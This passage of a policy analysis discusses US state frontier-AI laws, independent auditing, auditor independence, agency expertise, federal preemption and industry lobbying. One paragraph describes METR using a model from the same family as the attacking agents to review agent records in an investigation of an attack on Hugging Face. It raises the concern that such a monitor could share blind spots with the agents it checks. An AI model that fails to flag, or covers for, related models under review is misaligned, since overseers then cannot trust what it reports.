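Demand for independent evaluations is growing quickly. Johnson reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to them after this year's security incidents, and that nearly 30 countries have backed an international call for them. The EU, Illinois and perhaps California will compete for many of the same evaluators. But more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, which suggests interest in the profession extends beyond a few organizations.

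AI could do some of the work. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, including more than 70,000 messages, according to The Next Web (2026). Even so, the work took six days instead of the planned two. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that the model belonged to the same family as the attackers. If models in one family share a blind spot, such a model could miss the behavior the investigators were looking for.

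The investigation also used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which is 0.08% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with a few dozen employees might not be able to. OpenAI provided the credits for free, which kept METR's costs down but left it relying on the company it was investigating.

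A shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay an audit requirement or start with modest audits, and Illinois has done both. But it is a poor reason to have no requirement, because a legal deadline draws firms into the field, as the committee behind SB 53's deleted audit clause argued. In its analysis of AB 1405, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the state's register of auditors as preparation in case a future law requires independent auditing.

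### "Auditors go easy on the clients who pay them"

Supporters of regulation make this argument as often as opponents do. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of California's auditor laws, told Johnson that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in."

Financial auditing gives good reason to worry about auditors who depend on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accountants elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven for the 15% limit. There may be too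 few developers to support several such firms.

Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator funded by charity still needs the company's permission to examine its next model. If the company could respond to a harsh report by denying that access, the evaluator has a reason to soften its conclusions.

The people designing audit laws may have interests of their own. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the private certifiers the original bill would have created. A certifier with a financial stake in the system might favor rules that produce many certificates. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits against businesses, both opposed the original bill.

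However, a company also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own work, as it does under SB 53, and it has more to lose from a bad result than an outside firm does. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of commercial pressure overriding safety where regulators relied too much on the manufacturer's own certification. A somewhat biased auditor who has to sign a report may still be better than no auditor. In financial auditing, requiring the lead auditor's signature has improved results, and SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315 both require one.

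There are several ways to weaken the client's influence:

- a regulator or an industry levy could pay the auditor;
- insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk;
- rules could limit how soon people move between auditors and developers;
- standard contracts could make it harder for companies to shop for lenient terms;
- a public body could inspect audits and disqualify bad auditors.

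Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment system, because there is little evidence about which works best. The insurance option may be hard to start, since some insurers are excluding harm caused by AI from their policies.

This is the strongest of the objections to the Illinois law's audits. But the problem is the law's weak rules on auditor independence, which legislators could strengthen without abandoning audits. The amended RAISE Act already funds public oversight through a levy on developers, and California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators.

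### "A state agency would lack expertise and add overhead"

The unnamed stakeholders who wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from SB 1047 complained about overhead. A more serious objection is that the government may lack expertise. Frontier developers pay very high salaries, their methods change quickly, and governments can be slow to hire, so officials may be unable to challenge what engineers tell them. An agency might then issue outdated rules or give dangerous models official approval. Even Brundage and colleagues argue, for similar reasons, that governments shouldn't do most of the auditing.

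The AI Office's safety staff of 40 and the one full-time employee New York had announced by September partly support this view. The job moves of contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 also show how hard it can be to keep experts in public service. By the time Singer and colleagues published the report, Michael Chen had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but Dean Ball, who advised on it, had gone to OpenAI, and Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic.

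Britain is the best evidence that governments can recruit people who find problems companies have missed. Its AI Security Institute has technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. A single American state would probably struggle to match the institute's budget, but sharing the cost among developers would make it easier. Split equally among ten companies, £66 million would be £6.6 million each.

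An agency could also buy specialized tests from outside instead of testing models itself, and use its own staff to check that companies have filed their reports, investigate complaints, and set rules for auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can revoke their credentials. An AI equivalent could pay staff more than a government department does, while relying on government for its legal authority.

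This division of labor makes the expertise argument harder to use for legislators who prefer private audits without an agency, because someone must still judge whether the auditors are competent. In Illinois, the companies that hire the auditors largely make that judgment.

Disclosure rules also need an agency to keep them up to date with the technology. John Bailey at the American Enterprise Institute argues for transparency because AI outpaces prescriptive rules, but that argument applies equally to a list of required disclosures written in 2025. ARI argues that any federal version of SB 53 would need an agency that can change which companies the law covers and what they must report, since Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree.

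The history of SB 1047 offers little evidence that the overhead of a new agency was the real obstacle to the bill, since its main opponents still opposed it after legislators removed the Frontier Model Division. The overhead objection is strongest against an agency that would duplicate expert testing on a small budget, and weak against one that supervises auditors or makes sure somebody reads the reports.

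### "Differing state laws cost too much, and Congress should act"

There are fair reasons to prefer a federal law. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois requires a safeguard that other states don't, the company may apply it everywhere, so Illinois legislators in effect make rules for people who can't vote for them. Each state's extra deadlines and forms also take staff time. The threats are national too, and the federal government holds much of the relevant knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons.

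For now, though, the state laws differ less than this argument implies. Their thresholds and required framework subjects match, so a company can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest incident deadline everywhere. New York's registration and Illinois's audit add costs, but they don't conflict with the other states' requirements. The argument will become stronger if California passes AB 1 and other states don't follow.

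Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. All three states' frontier laws were still standing in early December 2026.

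Two proposals in Congress would go further. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). This would probably cover most of the three frontier laws. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, Illinois might be unable to enforce its audit requirement until early 2030, two years after it was due to begin.

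However, the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release and that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

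*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. It would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test models. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

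These proposals weaken the link between "Congress should act" and "states should require only disclosure." One includes more frequent audits than any state law, and the other includes a power to block releases, which the amended RAISE Act lacks. Someone could consistently want Congress to replace the state laws and also want audits, an agency, or both.

Federal pressure also does little to explain which state provisions survived. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any of these events. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement between mid-May and early June 2025, while the moratorium was before Congress, but a moratorium would have threatened the act with or without that requirement. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 two weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and removed it three months before Trump signed his order.

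The order came eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and it may have made matching California's law more attractive to her. But she and the bill's sponsors had already had months to negotiate, and her published objections concerned vague obligations and consistency between states. The timing alone can't show that the order changed the terms. In Illinois, the order didn't stop legislators from passing the strictest audit requirement of the three states more than five months later.

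### Did industry lobbying decide the outcome?

The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests a simpler explanation for SB 53, that the arguments about standards and expertise mattered less than what companies would accept.

The companies took different positions, and some changed theirs. The investors in the table are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies.

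| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Welcomed the December 2025 agreement | Supported |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Supported | Criticized the first version, then welcomed the agreement | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
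| Main investors | Both opposed | Andreessen Horowitz criticized it | Andreessen Horowitz opposed | A coalition backed by both objected to the audit |

"Trade group" means an organization that the company belongs to or backs, such as NetChoice or the Chamber of Progress. A trade group's position is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own statement, because some members may not share that position.

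The table gives weak support to the lobbying explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, neither of which produced an audit requirement, and supported Illinois's SB 315, which did. But there are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways. SB 315's audit was narrower than SB 1047's, and by 2026 there was more evidence that models could be dangerous.

The record of influence is clearest in these places:

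- **SB 1047:** Anthropic obtained many of the August 2024 changes, though perhaps not the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Legislators also brought the audit forward despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta.
- **SB 53:** The Assembly committee's own explanation for the changes is direct evidence that opponents influenced the bill, though not of who objected to the audit.
- **SB 315:** Anthropic's requests helped shape the amendments, which kept the audit.

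Technology companies lobbied heavily over the RAISE Act, and legislators removed its audit requirement in June 2025, but the bill history gives no reason for the removal. In November, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. That campaign came too late to have caused the removal. It might have influenced the December negotiations, and might also have served as a warning to legislators elsewhere, though the sponsors in Illinois went ahead anyway.

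The evidence that lobbying led to Newsom's veto is weaker still. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors all wanted him to reject SB 1047, but his veto message gave different reasons from most of theirs. He could also have been open to an argument against the bill without having been lobbied into it.

Divisions within the industry explain the results better than lobbying by a united industry, since the trade groups lost in Illinois and failed to stop SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to undergo the audits, testified for SB 315 in Illinois, so legislators could point to them when rejecting NetChoice's claim that audits were impossible. In California the year before, Anthropic had backed SB 53 without making an audit a condition of its support, which left the audit's supporters with no comparable ally among the large developers.

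However, company preferences do not explain the choice between agencies and auditors well. New York's final deal weakened the RAISE Act in ways companies might have wished, but it also created a supervisory office that large developers must pay for. Hochul's promise of an office to receive reports explains that provision better than anything in the table.
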